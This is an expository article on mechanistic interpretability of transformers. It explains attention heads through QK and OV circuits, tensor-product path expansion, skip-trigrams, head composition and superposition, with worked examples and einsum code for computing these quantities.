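# Transformer circuits: tracing information through attention heads and neurons with tensor products, annotated plots and attribution graphs

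## Transformers, circuits and the order of the work

Transformer circuits is a way of reverse engineering transformers, the type of network behind language models such as GPT-3 and Claude. An analyst takes a trained model apart, works out how the pieces affect each other, and proposes a small group of them as the explanation of something the model does. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to recover the algorithms inside neural networks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

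The approach began with image models in March 2020, when a group at OpenAI introduced the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill about InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One of these articles, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), argued that single neurons, and even single weights, are worth studying closely. By December 2021 Chris Olah was at Anthropic, where he and Elhage's group applied the idea to text in a paper that Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in their course notes *Formulation*, credit with the switch to language models. That paper covered only very small transformers, with at most two layers and none of the neurons that a full model has. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) included the neurons' share of the computation by using attribution graphs, which chart how the active parts of a model affect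 each other on one prompt. It presented graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the method. Anthropic's own series was still running in June 2026, when it published *Circuits Updates* (2026).

### One prompt through the model

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, finishes a line like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary". The sentence is short enough for researchers to trace how the model processes it from input to output.

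GPT-2 works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The example sentence has fourteen tokens (thirteen words and a comma). For each token, the model looks up a vector in its embedding matrix $W_E$ and adds another vector that encodes the position. The result is fourteen vectors of $d$ numbers each.

These vectors are the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every later part of the model takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back in, which researchers call reading and writing. The stream does no processing of its own, so after the last layer, the vector at each position is the original embedding plus everything the layers added there. The stream's individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that touches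 it to match, would leave the model's output unchanged.

Layer normalisation takes each layer's input vector, subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that most circuit analyses can nearly ignore this step because, if one treats the standard deviation as a constant, the rest is linear apart from a fixed offset and can be folded into the weights that follow.

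Each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers then runs 12 attention heads side by side. A head copies information from some token positions to others. From the stream vector $x_i$ at each position it computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ fixes how much position $i$ takes from position $j$:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

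Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector, and the softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. These shares form the attention pattern $A$. The condition $j \le i$ restricts each position to drawing on itself and earlier tokens. In sentences like the one about Mary, three heads in the later layers give the correct name an average share of 0.59 at the final "to", and their output there raises that name's score as the next token.

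Transformer code usually stacks the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is equivalent to splitting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its own block, and adding the products. An analyst can therefore treat each head's output as a separate term in a sum.

After the heads comes the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), also called the feed-forward layer. It works on each position separately and moves nothing between tokens. Neuron $u$ takes the dot product of the stream with its input weights, passes the result through a nonlinear function $g$, and adds its output vector to the stream in proportion:

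$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_u g(w^{\mathrm{in}}_u \cdot x)\; w^{\mathrm{out}}_u$$

An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Unlike the stream's coordinates, neurons have a special status, because $g$ acts on each one separately and a rotation would change the result. Ferrando and colleagues write that this makes a neuron more likely to mean something on its own, but it doesn't guarantee that it will.

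After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the final "to" once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives a logit, or score, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the logits to probabilities. Across 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found that, on average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong name's and the right name received 49% of the probability. A gap of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John" ($e^{3.56} \approx 35$).

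Because $W_U$ is linear, it can act on each term of the sum separately:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\Big(\text{embedding} + \sum \text{head outputs} + \sum \text{MLP outputs}\Big)$$

Each head and each MLP layer thus makes its own direct contribution to the score of "Mary", up to the scaling in the final normalisation. But a head in layer 3 also affects the score indirectly, through every later head and neuron that uses its output. The formula above does not include these indirect routes, which circuits are meant to describe.

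### What counts as a circuit

Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a subgraph of a neural network. The nodes are neurons or directions, where a direction is any linear combination of the neurons in a layer. Edges connect nodes in adjacent layers and carry the weights that the network learned. If $W$ is the weight matrix between two adjacent layers, the edge between a direction $n_1$ in the first and a direction $n_2$ in the second has weight $n_1 W n_2^{\top}$, with both directions written as row vectors.

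The weights in InceptionV1 turned out to be interpretable. The network has neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle, and they take their input largely from simpler curve detectors one step earlier. The weights along the curve are positive between detectors with similar orientations and negative between detectors with opposite orientations. Each neuron is therefore excited by small pieces of its curve and inhibited by pieces that bend the other way. This explanation is falsifiable because a person who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when someone edits a weight.

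Transformers fit this definition badly. Every layer adds to a shared stream, so a neuron in layer 2 connects to one in layer 30 as directly as to one in layer 3. How strongly one token position affects another depends on the attention pattern, which is different for every prompt, so the edge between them has no fixed weight.

Later papers loosened the definition. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour, where the nodes can be any terms in the model's computation, such as attention heads, neurons or embeddings, and the edges are the interactions between them. They say this is coarser than the 2020 definition. Their circuit for the Mary sentences consists of 26 attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues report that parts of the literature now use "circuit" for any subgraph of components whose edge weights come from some attribution method or intervention.

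The looser usage has made larger models easier to study, but the word now covers claims of quite different strength. An edge in the 2020 sense is a weight and holds for every input, whereas an edge found by experiment holds for the sentences in that experiment. Ameisen and colleagues say the field's goal is a graph whose units and edges are interpretable and valid on all inputs, and they concede that their own graphs are valid only for the prompt at hand.

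### Features, and why neurons make poor units

The 2020 definition assumes that the nodes mean something. Olah and colleagues called such a node a feature. Formally, a feature is any function that gives one number per input. In practice, it is a direction in a layer's activations, ideally one that responds to a property a person can name. The team had several independent kinds of evidence for the curve detectors. Photographs that strongly activated the neurons showed curves at the expected angle. Rotating a photograph stopped one detector from firing and activated its neighbour. They also set the weights by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. They acknowledged that researchers were divided and that many doubted whether apparently meaningful neurons were what they seemed.

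Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. One in InceptionV1, labelled 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Synthetic images made to activate it show whiskers, fur and shiny bonnets, with no common element. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to analyse. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine one at a time.

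The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. In an early example from InceptionV1, one layer has a clean car detector that responds to windows above wheels, but in the next layer the car feature is spread over neurons that mostly detect dogs. A space with $n$ dimensions can fit only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear together.

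*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reproduced the effect in networks small enough to understand completely. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) gives the set-up as follows. A list of feature values $x$ passes into a space with fewer dimensions, and the network tries to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} h + b)$$

The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If $w_i$ is the direction that $W$ assigns to feature $i$, then output $i$ before the ReLU equals

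$$|w_i|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j + b_i$$

and the sum in the middle is interference from the other features. Suppose five features share two dimensions, as unit vectors spaced 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active with value 1, its two neighbours pick up 0.31 each and the two far ones −0.81. A bias of −0.31 and the ReLU reduce all four to zero, while the active feature comes back as 0.69. The values are off but the network has the right feature. Now let two features be active with a silent one between them. Each pushes the other down by 0.81, so both come back as zero, and the silent feature reads 0.31. Superposition pays only if such collisions are rare, that is, if features are sparse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a second condition, that the task can tolerate small errors, and infers that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition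 while frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

All of this is exact for the toy networks but still a hypothesis for real ones. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) warns that treating features as directions may break down in more realistic settings. There is still fairly good circumstantial evidence for the hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that neurons with one clean meaning seem to be rare in large language models. The residual stream is under even more pressure than the neurons. Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the layers so far contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions to carry their output.

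None of the obvious units is satisfactory. The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, neurons are often polysemantic, and whole heads and MLP layers play many unrelated roles across the text a model handles, even where a single role stands out on one task. The remaining option is to train a second network that re-expresses the model's activations as a much longer list of features, few of them active at a time. These features are easier to name, but they only approximate the model and introduce their own errors. Ameisen and colleagues call the search for better units a central problem in the field. The choice of units limits the rest of the analysis, because a connection between two units is only as intelligible as the units themselves.

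### The order of the work

A circuit analysis starts with a behaviour. Researchers were still using the Mary sentences in 2026, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives three practical reasons. The answer is a single token, which makes it easy to score, GPT-2 small gets some prompts right and others wrong, and the names, places and sentence patterns vary in controlled ways. These are good reasons, but they favour behaviours that come down to one token. Next the analyst chooses units, computes the connections between them, and reads the resulting plots or graph to form a hypothesis. The analyst then tests the hypothesis by intervening on the model, and finally states how far the claim applies. The table shows how two of the main studies carried out each step. The 2025 example is a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with the acronym of an invented organisation, the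 National Digital Analytics Group.

| Step | Wang and colleagues | Ameisen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a behaviour | Naming the right person, in sentences from 15 templates | Completing "NDAG" after the "N" |
| Choose units | Attention heads at particular token positions | Features of a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the MLP layers |
| Compute connections | Swap in a head's output from a sentence with other names, along chosen routes only | Calculate the linear effect of each active feature on later ones |
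| Read the result | Attention patterns of the heads with large effects | A pruned graph, with features labelled and grouped by hand |
| Intervene | Replace heads with their average output | Reverse the sign of a group of features |
| State the scope | One model, one family of sentences, no account of the MLP layers | One prompt, no account of why heads attend where they do |

Ameisen and colleagues divide reverse engineering into four steps: decomposing the model into units, describing those units, characterising the connections between them, and validating the descriptions by intervention. The description step can come at different points. In the 2025 work, researchers can do much of it before they build a graph, because they can look up a feature's meaning in the texts that activate it. Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. They found which heads had an effect,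 then asked what those heads did, and repeated the cycle for each group of heads.

The four steps leave out choosing a behaviour and stating the scope, both of which a reader needs in order to compare two circuits. The 26 heads account for how GPT-2 small picks between two names in sentences that follow a set pattern. New experiments are needed to find out whether the same heads do the same job in a novel, or in the sentence about Mary when a third person is added.

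## Writing a transformer as a sum of paths

Multiplying out $(1 + a)(1 + b)$ gives $1 + a + b + ab$. Elhage and colleagues expand a transformer in the same way, which they call path expansion. Each layer keeps the residual stream as it was (the 1) and adds something to it (the $a$ or the $b$), so a stack of layers is a product. Each term of the expanded product corresponds to one route from input to output. With two layers, a route can bypass both, go through one, or go through both. For a model with only attention layers and no normalisation, the expansion is exact once the attention patterns are fixed, and it turns weights between arbitrary coordinates into weights between words. Elhage and colleagues don't claim the mathematics is new, and Dong and colleagues had already derived the same structure in a study of what transformers can express.

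### One attention head as a single expression

The expansion needs every layer in the form "stream plus additions". Attention layers already have it, since each head's output is a separate term in a sum. If $r^h$ is head $h$'s attention-weighted average of the value vectors at some position, and $W_O^h$ is its block of the output matrix, then

$$W_O\begin{bmatrix} r^{1}\\ r^{2}\\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} W_O^{1} & W_O^{2} & \cdots \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} r^{1}\\ r^{2}\\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \sum_h W_O^h\, r^h$$

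None of these terms depends on what the other heads in the layer did.

Recall the output of a single head:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ change the vector at each position and leave the positions apart. The attention pattern $A$ mixes positions and treats all coordinates of the vectors alike. The symbol $\otimes$, for the tensor or Kronecker product, expresses both kinds of action at once. The matrix on its left acts across positions, and the matrix on its right acts on the vector at each position:

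$$\big((A \otimes W)\cdot x\big)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W x_j$$

An identity matrix, $\mathrm{Id}$, on either side leaves that side alone. The formula for a head becomes

$$h(x) = (\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_O)\,(A \otimes \mathrm{Id})\,(\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_V)\cdot x = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\cdot x$$

because the two sides multiply separately: $(A\otimes B)(C\otimes D) = AC\otimes BD$. A LessWrong post, *understanding the tensor product formulation in transformer*, works through the same identity index by index and concludes that it has nothing to do with attention in particular. Any matrix product $ABC$ is also $(A\otimes C)\cdot B$, provided that $C$ acts by multiplying from the right. Some authors, among them Ferrando and colleagues, store the stream vectors as rows instead of columns, so the same product appears in their equations as $W_V W_O$.

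The attention pattern also fits on one line. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K x_j$, so with the stream vectors as the columns of $x$,

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\big(x^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x\big)$$

Here the softmax runs over each row and skips later tokens, and the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ has gone into $W_Q$.

The equations no longer contain queries, keys or values. A head depends on its four weight matrices only through two products. The QK circuit, $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, determines what it writes when it attends there. An analyst can study each circuit separately, although running a model in this form would be too slow to be practical.

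Positional encoding complicates the QK side. With standard positional embeddings, the position vectors go through $W_{QK}$ along with the token vectors. Rotary embeddings, a popular alternative, rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe the score as a dot product of two linear maps of the stream and note that these maps vary with position when a model uses rotary embeddings. Such a model has a different $W_{QK}$ for each distance between two tokens.

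### From bigrams to one layer of attention

A transformer with no layers at all embeds the current token and immediately turns the embedding into logits:

$$T = W_U W_E$$

A zero-layer model has no access to earlier tokens, so it can at best learn bigram statistics, or how often each token follows the current one. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained such a model on a simplified version of the Mary sentences. Each prompt has three names, two of them the same, followed by a marker, and the model must give the name that occurs once. The marker is the same in every prompt, so the zero-layer model gave each of the six names in the vocabulary a probability of about 16.7%.

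The term $W_U W_E$ reappears in the expansion of every larger model as the direct path from the embedding to the logits. In those models, other terms supply some of the bigram statistics, so this term no longer has to represent all of them. According to Elhage and colleagues, it often covers pairs that no general grammatical rule would predict, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Its role in predicting the next token also explains why the unembedding is not simply the inverse of the embedding, since an exact inverse would make every token predict itself.

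For one layer of attention, let $t$ hold the tokens of the prompt, each as a vector with a single 1 at its place in the vocabulary. The model is a product of embedding, attention layer and unembedding:

$$T(t) = (\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_E)\cdot t$$

Multiplied out, it is a sum with one term for the direct path and one for each head:

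$$T(t) = \Big(\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\Big)\cdot t$$

$$A^h = \mathrm{softmax}\big(t^{\top} W_E^{\top} W_{QK}^h W_E\, t\big)$$

The expanded OV and QK circuits are both matrices with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Each entry of the expanded OV circuit, $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$, gives how much attending to one token changes the logit of another. Each entry of the expanded QK circuit, $W_E^{\top} W_{QK}^h W_E$, gives the attention score between two tokens.

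The softmax is the only nonlinear step left. Elhage and colleagues get around it with a thought experiment in which they run the model twice. They record every head's attention pattern in the first run, then force the heads to use those patterns in the second, whatever the tokens are. With the patterns frozen, every $A^h$ is a constant and the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

An example small enough to do by hand has a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C. The embedding and unembedding are identity matrices, the model has one head with $W_{OV} = 2\,\mathrm{Id}$, and the context is "A B". Say B's attention scores are $\ln 3$ for A and 0 for itself. The softmax turns these into weights of $3/(3+1) = 0.75$ and $1/(3+1) = 0.25$. The logits for the token after B, in the order A, B, C, are then:

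| Path | Calculation | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | embedding of B | (0, 1, 0) |
| Head | 2 × (0.75 × A + 0.25 × B) | (1.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Total | | (1.5, 1.5, 0) |

A and B each get 45% of the probability, and C gets 10%. A's score comes entirely from the head, while two thirds of B's score comes from the direct path.

If we replace A with C and keep the pattern frozen, the head's output becomes (0, 0.5, 1.5) and the total becomes (0, 1.5, 1.5). The real model would compute a new pattern for "C B". If B's score for C were 0, the weights would be 0.5 each and the total would be (0, 2, 1). The frozen model is exact for the prompt that supplied the pattern. For any other prompt, it gives the logits that would result if the content changed but the attention did not.

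Adhikari's models show the same kind of sum in trained weights. With one layer and one head, the model gave each of the two names in the prompt a probability of about 0.5, but with two heads it was always right. One head's output pointed mostly along the sum of the two names' embeddings (right plus wrong), and the other's mostly along their difference (right minus wrong). When the two outputs are added, the wrong name roughly cancels and the right one doubles. The second head also wrote a little in the direction of the sum, so the split between the heads is not exact. Every training batch contained all 60 possible prompts, so there was no held-out test.

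### Skip-trigrams

Each head term involves three tokens: a source the head attends to, a destination it attends from, and an output whose logit it raises or lowers. Elhage and colleagues call this triple a skip-trigram and write it as source… destination output. In the example above, "A… B A" is a skip-trigram with a positive effect. They searched the expanded matrices of trained one-layer models for large entries and found many skip-trigrams. For instance, when "Israel" appears earlier in the text, "nes" becomes more likely after "K", as in "Knesset".

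Most heads in these models use much of their capacity for copying. When a head attends to a token, it raises the probability of that token, and the QK circuit restricts this to places where the token could plausibly come next. Copying can also work when the same word is tokenized in two ways. "Ralph" with a space in front is often a single token, but at the start of a paragraph the name splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from the "R" back to the full name and predict "alph".

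The form of the head term also limits what a head can learn. The effect of a skip-trigram is a product of two factors: how much the destination attends to the source, and how much the source raises the output. No factor depends on destination and output together. Suppose a head learns both "keep… in mind" and "keep… at bay". Let "in" give "keep" an attention weight of 0.5 and "at" give it 0.4, and let "keep" raise "mind" by 4 and "bay" by 3 for each unit of attention. The head then adds:

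| | mind | bay |
|---|---|---|
| keep… in | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| keep… at | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The head also has to raise "keep… in bay" and "keep… at mind", and with these numbers both nonsense phrases gain more than "keep… at bay". The direct path can correct some of this, since it depends on whether the current token is "in" or "at", but any correction applies to every "in" in every text. Elhage and colleagues call these errors bugs and found them often, though they suspect the tradeoff benefits the model overall. They did not measure how much the bugs reduced prediction accuracy.

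A one-layer model is more than a table of skip-trigrams, because the attention weights in a row have to add up to one. Put a C at the start of the example, so that the context is "C A B", and let B's score for C be $\ln 12$. The weights on C, A and B are now 12/16, 3/16 and 1/16. A's contribution to its own logit falls from 1.5 to 0.375, although the QK entry for A and B and the OV entry for A are unchanged. If the OV circuit mapped C to zero, C would add nothing to any logit and would still cut A's effect to a quarter. This could switch a head off in certain kinds of text, and someone reading only the entries for A and B would miss it. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the pattern depends on all the source tokens at once, but they give this little attention in their account of skip-trigrams.

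Adhikari's claim that the name task is beyond bigram and skip-gram models is true only of skip-trigrams that ignore position. For these to favour John in a prompt with one John and two Marys, each name must lower its own score relative to the other names, but then a name that isn't in the prompt scores highest. A simple table that uses position can solve the task by adding 1 for the name in each of the first two places and subtracting 1 for the name in the third. "John Mary Mary" then gives John 1 and Mary 0, while "John Mary John" gives John 0 and Mary 1. Adhikari's ablation also suggests that position matters, since a two-head model trained without positional embeddings reached only about 70% accuracy.

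Elhage and colleagues say that researchers "fully understand" one-layer attention-only models in the sense that a person can understand the weights of a giant linear regression, or what it means to query a large database. In their view, no algorithmic mystery remains. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one expanded matrix has 2.5 billion entries. A model with 12 heads has 24 such matrices plus the direct path, which is too much for anyone to hold in mind without a way to summarise it.

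Individual entries can also mislead. An entry in one head may be zero only because another head already has the same effect. QK entries for different destination tokens aren't comparable, because adding the same amount to all of one destination's scores leaves its attention unchanged. The comparison with a regression is somewhat loose for this reason and because tokens compete for attention, whereas the effect of one input in a regression doesn't shrink when another is present.

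### Two layers and three kinds of composition

With a second attention layer, the product has one more factor:

$$T(t) = (\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_{h_2} A^{h_2}\otimes W_{OV}^{h_2}\Big)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_{h_1} A^{h_1}\otimes W_{OV}^{h_1}\Big)(\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_E)\cdot t$$

The expansion again contains the direct path and a term for each individual head, now from both layers. It also contains a new kind of term for every pair of heads:

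$$(A^{h_2}A^{h_1}) \otimes (W_U\, W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E)$$

Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. Like a real head, it has an attention pattern, $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$, and an OV circuit, $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$. If both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. If one head finds the subject of a clause and the other finds the previous clause, the pair can find the subject of the previous clause.

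We can add a second layer to the hand-worked example, with a head that attends only from B to itself and has $W_{OV} = \mathrm{Id}$. After the first layer, the stream at B is (1.5, 1.5, 0), so the new head adds the same vector again. This vector has two parts: (0, 1, 0) comes from the new head acting on B's own embedding, and (1.5, 0.5, 0) comes from the virtual head, which passes on the first head's output.

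The product $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$ is an example of a virtual weight. Two units that communicate only through the residual stream have no weights of their own between them, but multiplying the output weights of the earlier one by the input weights of the later one gives the connection that the stream implies. This works across any number of layers. For attention heads there are three such connections, because a head reads the stream through three matrices. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) defines them by which matrix reads in a subspace that an earlier head has affected:

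- In Q-composition it is the query matrix. The earlier head's output at the destination changes what the later head looks for.
- In K-composition it is the key matrix. The earlier head's output at a source position changes which queries that position matches.
- In V-composition it is the value matrix. The earlier head's output becomes part of what the later head moves, and the result is a virtual head.

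Q- and K-composition don't appear in the expansion of the logits, because they happen inside the patterns $A^{h_2}$, which that expansion takes as given. To see them, one has to expand the attention scores of the second layer as well. The stream now contains the outputs of first-layer heads on both the query side and the key side, so the terms need three slots, $A_q \otimes A_k \otimes W$. The pattern $A_q$ describes how information moved between tokens before it reached the query, $A_k$ does the same for the key, and $W$ turns the two tokens into a score. Written out for positions $i$ and $j$, one term contributes

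$$\sum_{a,b} (A_q)_{ia}\,(A_k)_{jb}\; t_a^{\top}\, W\, t_b$$

For a second-layer head with QK circuit $W_{QK}$, there are four types of term:

| Type | Movement | $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| No composition | $\mathrm{Id}\otimes\mathrm{Id}$ | $W_E^{\top} W_{QK} W_E$ |
| Q-composition | $A^{h}\otimes\mathrm{Id}$ | $W_E^{\top} (W_{OV}^{h})^{\top} W_{QK} W_E$ |
| K-composition | $\mathrm{Id}\otimes A^{h}$ | $W_E^{\top} W_{QK} W_{OV}^{h} W_E$ |
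| Both | $A^{h}\otimes A^{h'}$ | $W_E^{\top} (W_{OV}^{h})^{\top} W_{QK} W_{OV}^{h'} W_E$ |

If the head $h$ in the K-composition row attends to the previous token, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ depends on the token at $i$ and the token just before $j$. A second-layer head can therefore attend to a position based on the token before it. No content-based head in a one-layer model can do this, and it is the basis of the induction head.

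V-composition is different because it yields only another head-like object: moving information twice is still moving information. Q- and K-composition act inside the softmax and don't reduce to a product of this kind. They also seem to matter more in small models. Adhikari's model with two layers of one head each passed information between its layers mainly through queries and keys. Elhage and colleagues measured the contribution of the virtual heads in a two-layer model directly, using frozen patterns:

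1. Run the model normally and save all the attention patterns.
2. Run it again with those patterns, save each head's output, but add nothing to the stream. The loss (the prediction error) is that of the direct path alone.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output from the previous run to the stream. The loss now includes individual heads but no virtual ones.
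4. Repeat. Each further run admits paths through one more head.

The differences in loss between runs measure how much paths of each length contribute, so there is no need to list the paths. Virtual heads added little, and most of the benefit came from individual heads in the second layer. The first layer could still be important, because it also influences where the second layer attends. The saved patterns already contain that influence, so the test can't measure Q- and K-composition. Elhage and colleagues also suspect that virtual heads matter more in larger models, which have far more of them.

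### What the rewriting costs

Normalisation is the mildest problem. All of it can be folded into the next weights except the division by the standard deviation, which depends on the whole vector. This division scales everything that passes through it by the same number, so every path remains but its strength changes. If other components double the standard deviation at some position, every path from there into the next layer loses half its strength. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat normalisation as a variable reweighting of the paths. This reweighting makes it hard to compare paths through different sets of layers, or virtual heads built from different layers. Normalising each row of the embedding table in advance avoids the issue in the first layer. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, doesn't subtract the mean but keeps a similar division.

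The number of paths is a more serious obstacle. With 12 heads per layer, one layer gives 13 terms, two layers give $13^2 = 169$, and the score of a single second-layer head has another 169. Even without its MLP layers, the 12-layer GPT-2 small would have $13^{12}$ terms, about 23 trillion, in its logits alone. Most of these may be negligible, but the algebra doesn't show which ones matter.

The expansion cannot continue through MLP layers, because their neurons are nonlinear. If one path contributes 2 to the input of a ReLU neuron and another contributes −3, the neuron outputs 0, but the two paths taken separately would give 2 and 0. The output is therefore not a sum over paths, and the architecture has no equivalent of freezing the attention pattern for MLP layers. One can expand up to a neuron's input and start again from its output, but this only helps if the neuron is interpretable. MLP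 layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them, so Elhage and colleagues estimate that attention-only analysis can explain less than the remaining third.

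## Computing the tensor products

Computing the terms of a path expansion takes one basic operation, contraction. Contracting two tensors (arrays of numbers with any number of indices) means multiplying the entries that agree on a shared index and summing over that index. Matrix multiplication is a familiar example, since $\sum_j A_{ij}B_{jk}$ sums over $j$ and leaves a matrix with indices $i$ and $k$.

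Python programmers usually write contractions with einsum, which Wiebe introduced in the NumPy library in 2011, according to *It's All Just Vectorization* (2026). The function takes a string with one letter per index, such as `'ij,jk->ik'` for the matrix product. A comma separates the inputs, and the letters after the arrow are the indices of the result. Einsum sums over any letter that is missing after the arrow, so `'ij->i'` adds up each row of a matrix. It keeps any letter that appears on both sides, so `'bij,bjk->bik'` multiplies a batch of matrix pairs, one pair for each value of $b$.

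The head formula $(A \otimes W)\cdot x$ becomes the einsum string `'ij,df,jf->id'`. Multiplying by the attention pattern $A$ sums over the source position $j$, and multiplying by $W$ sums over the stream coordinate $f$. This avoids building $A \otimes W$ itself, which would have about 618 billion entries for GPT-2 small at full context length.

### An attention head in seven lines

The code below uses seven letters. The sizes for GPT-2 come from *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024).

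| Letter | Index | Size |
|---|---|---|
| i | destination position, which attends | up to 1,024 |
| j | source position, which the head attends to | up to 1,024 |
| h | head within the layer | 12 |
| e | coordinate inside a head | 64 |
| d, f | coordinate of the residual stream | 768 |
| v | token in the vocabulary | 50,257 |

With `x` as the normalised stream that the layer reads, all the heads of one layer take seven lines:

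```
q      = einsum('id,hed->hie', x, W_Q)
k      = einsum('jd,hed->hje', x, W_K)
val    = einsum('jd,hed->hje', x, W_V)
scores = einsum('hie,hje->hij', q, k) / sqrt(64)
A      = softmax(mask(scores))          # over j
r      = einsum('hij,hje->hie', A, val)
out    = einsum('hie,hde->hid', r, W_O)
```

The last line gives the output of each head separately. Without the `h` after the arrow, einsum would add the heads together and return what the layer writes to the stream. Keeping the heads separate takes more memory. At full context, `out` has 9.4 million entries per layer, while the summed output has 0.8 million. The result vectors `r` also have only 0.8 million, so storing them and multiplying by $W_O$ when needed saves memory.

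Direct logit attribution measures how much each head adds to one logit without going through later layers. Take `out` at the last position, divide it by the standard deviation from the final normalisation, and contract it with the unembedding row `u` of the chosen token:

```
contribution = einsum('hd,d->h', out_last / scale, u)
```

For the sentence about Mary and John, `u` can be the row for "Mary" minus the row for "John", which gives each head's contribution to the difference between the two logits. Replacing `u` with the whole matrix $W_U$ and the string with `'hd,vd->hv'` gives every head's effect on every token's logit. Applying `'hj,hje,hde,d->hj'` to the last row of the pattern, the values, $W_O$ and `u` splits each head's contribution by source position. This shows how much of a head's support for "Mary" came from the name's position in the sentence.

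Einsum checks that the sizes agree, but it can't check what the letters mean. For example, `'id,hed,hef,jf->hij'` computes the scores without computing queries or keys first, and `d` and `f` both index stream coordinates. If someone writes `d` for both, the code still runs because the sizes match, but it only multiplies each query-side coordinate with the same coordinate on the key side, so the scores are wrong. Longer names help, and the einops library accepts whole words as index names. *Formalizing einsum with Named Tensor Notation* (2026) notes that libraries like Quimb attach the names to the tensors themselves.

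### Keeping the products factored

At four bytes each, the 2.5 billion entries of one expanded OV circuit, $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, take up 10 gigabytes. But everything the head moves has to pass through 64 dimensions, so the matrix has rank 64 at most. One can split the product at that point:

$$\underbrace{(W_U W_O)}_{50{,}000 \times 64}\;\underbrace{(W_V W_E)}_{64 \times 50{,}000}$$

The two factors have 6.4 million entries in total and take up about 26 megabytes. Computing one entry of the full matrix takes a dot product of 64 terms, and computing a row takes 3.2 million multiplications. Elhage and colleagues recommend finding the narrowest point in any chain of matrices and storing the chain as two factors, split at that point. In their experience, the choice of algorithm often makes the difference between a calculation that is painfully slow on a GPU and one that is instantaneous on a CPU.

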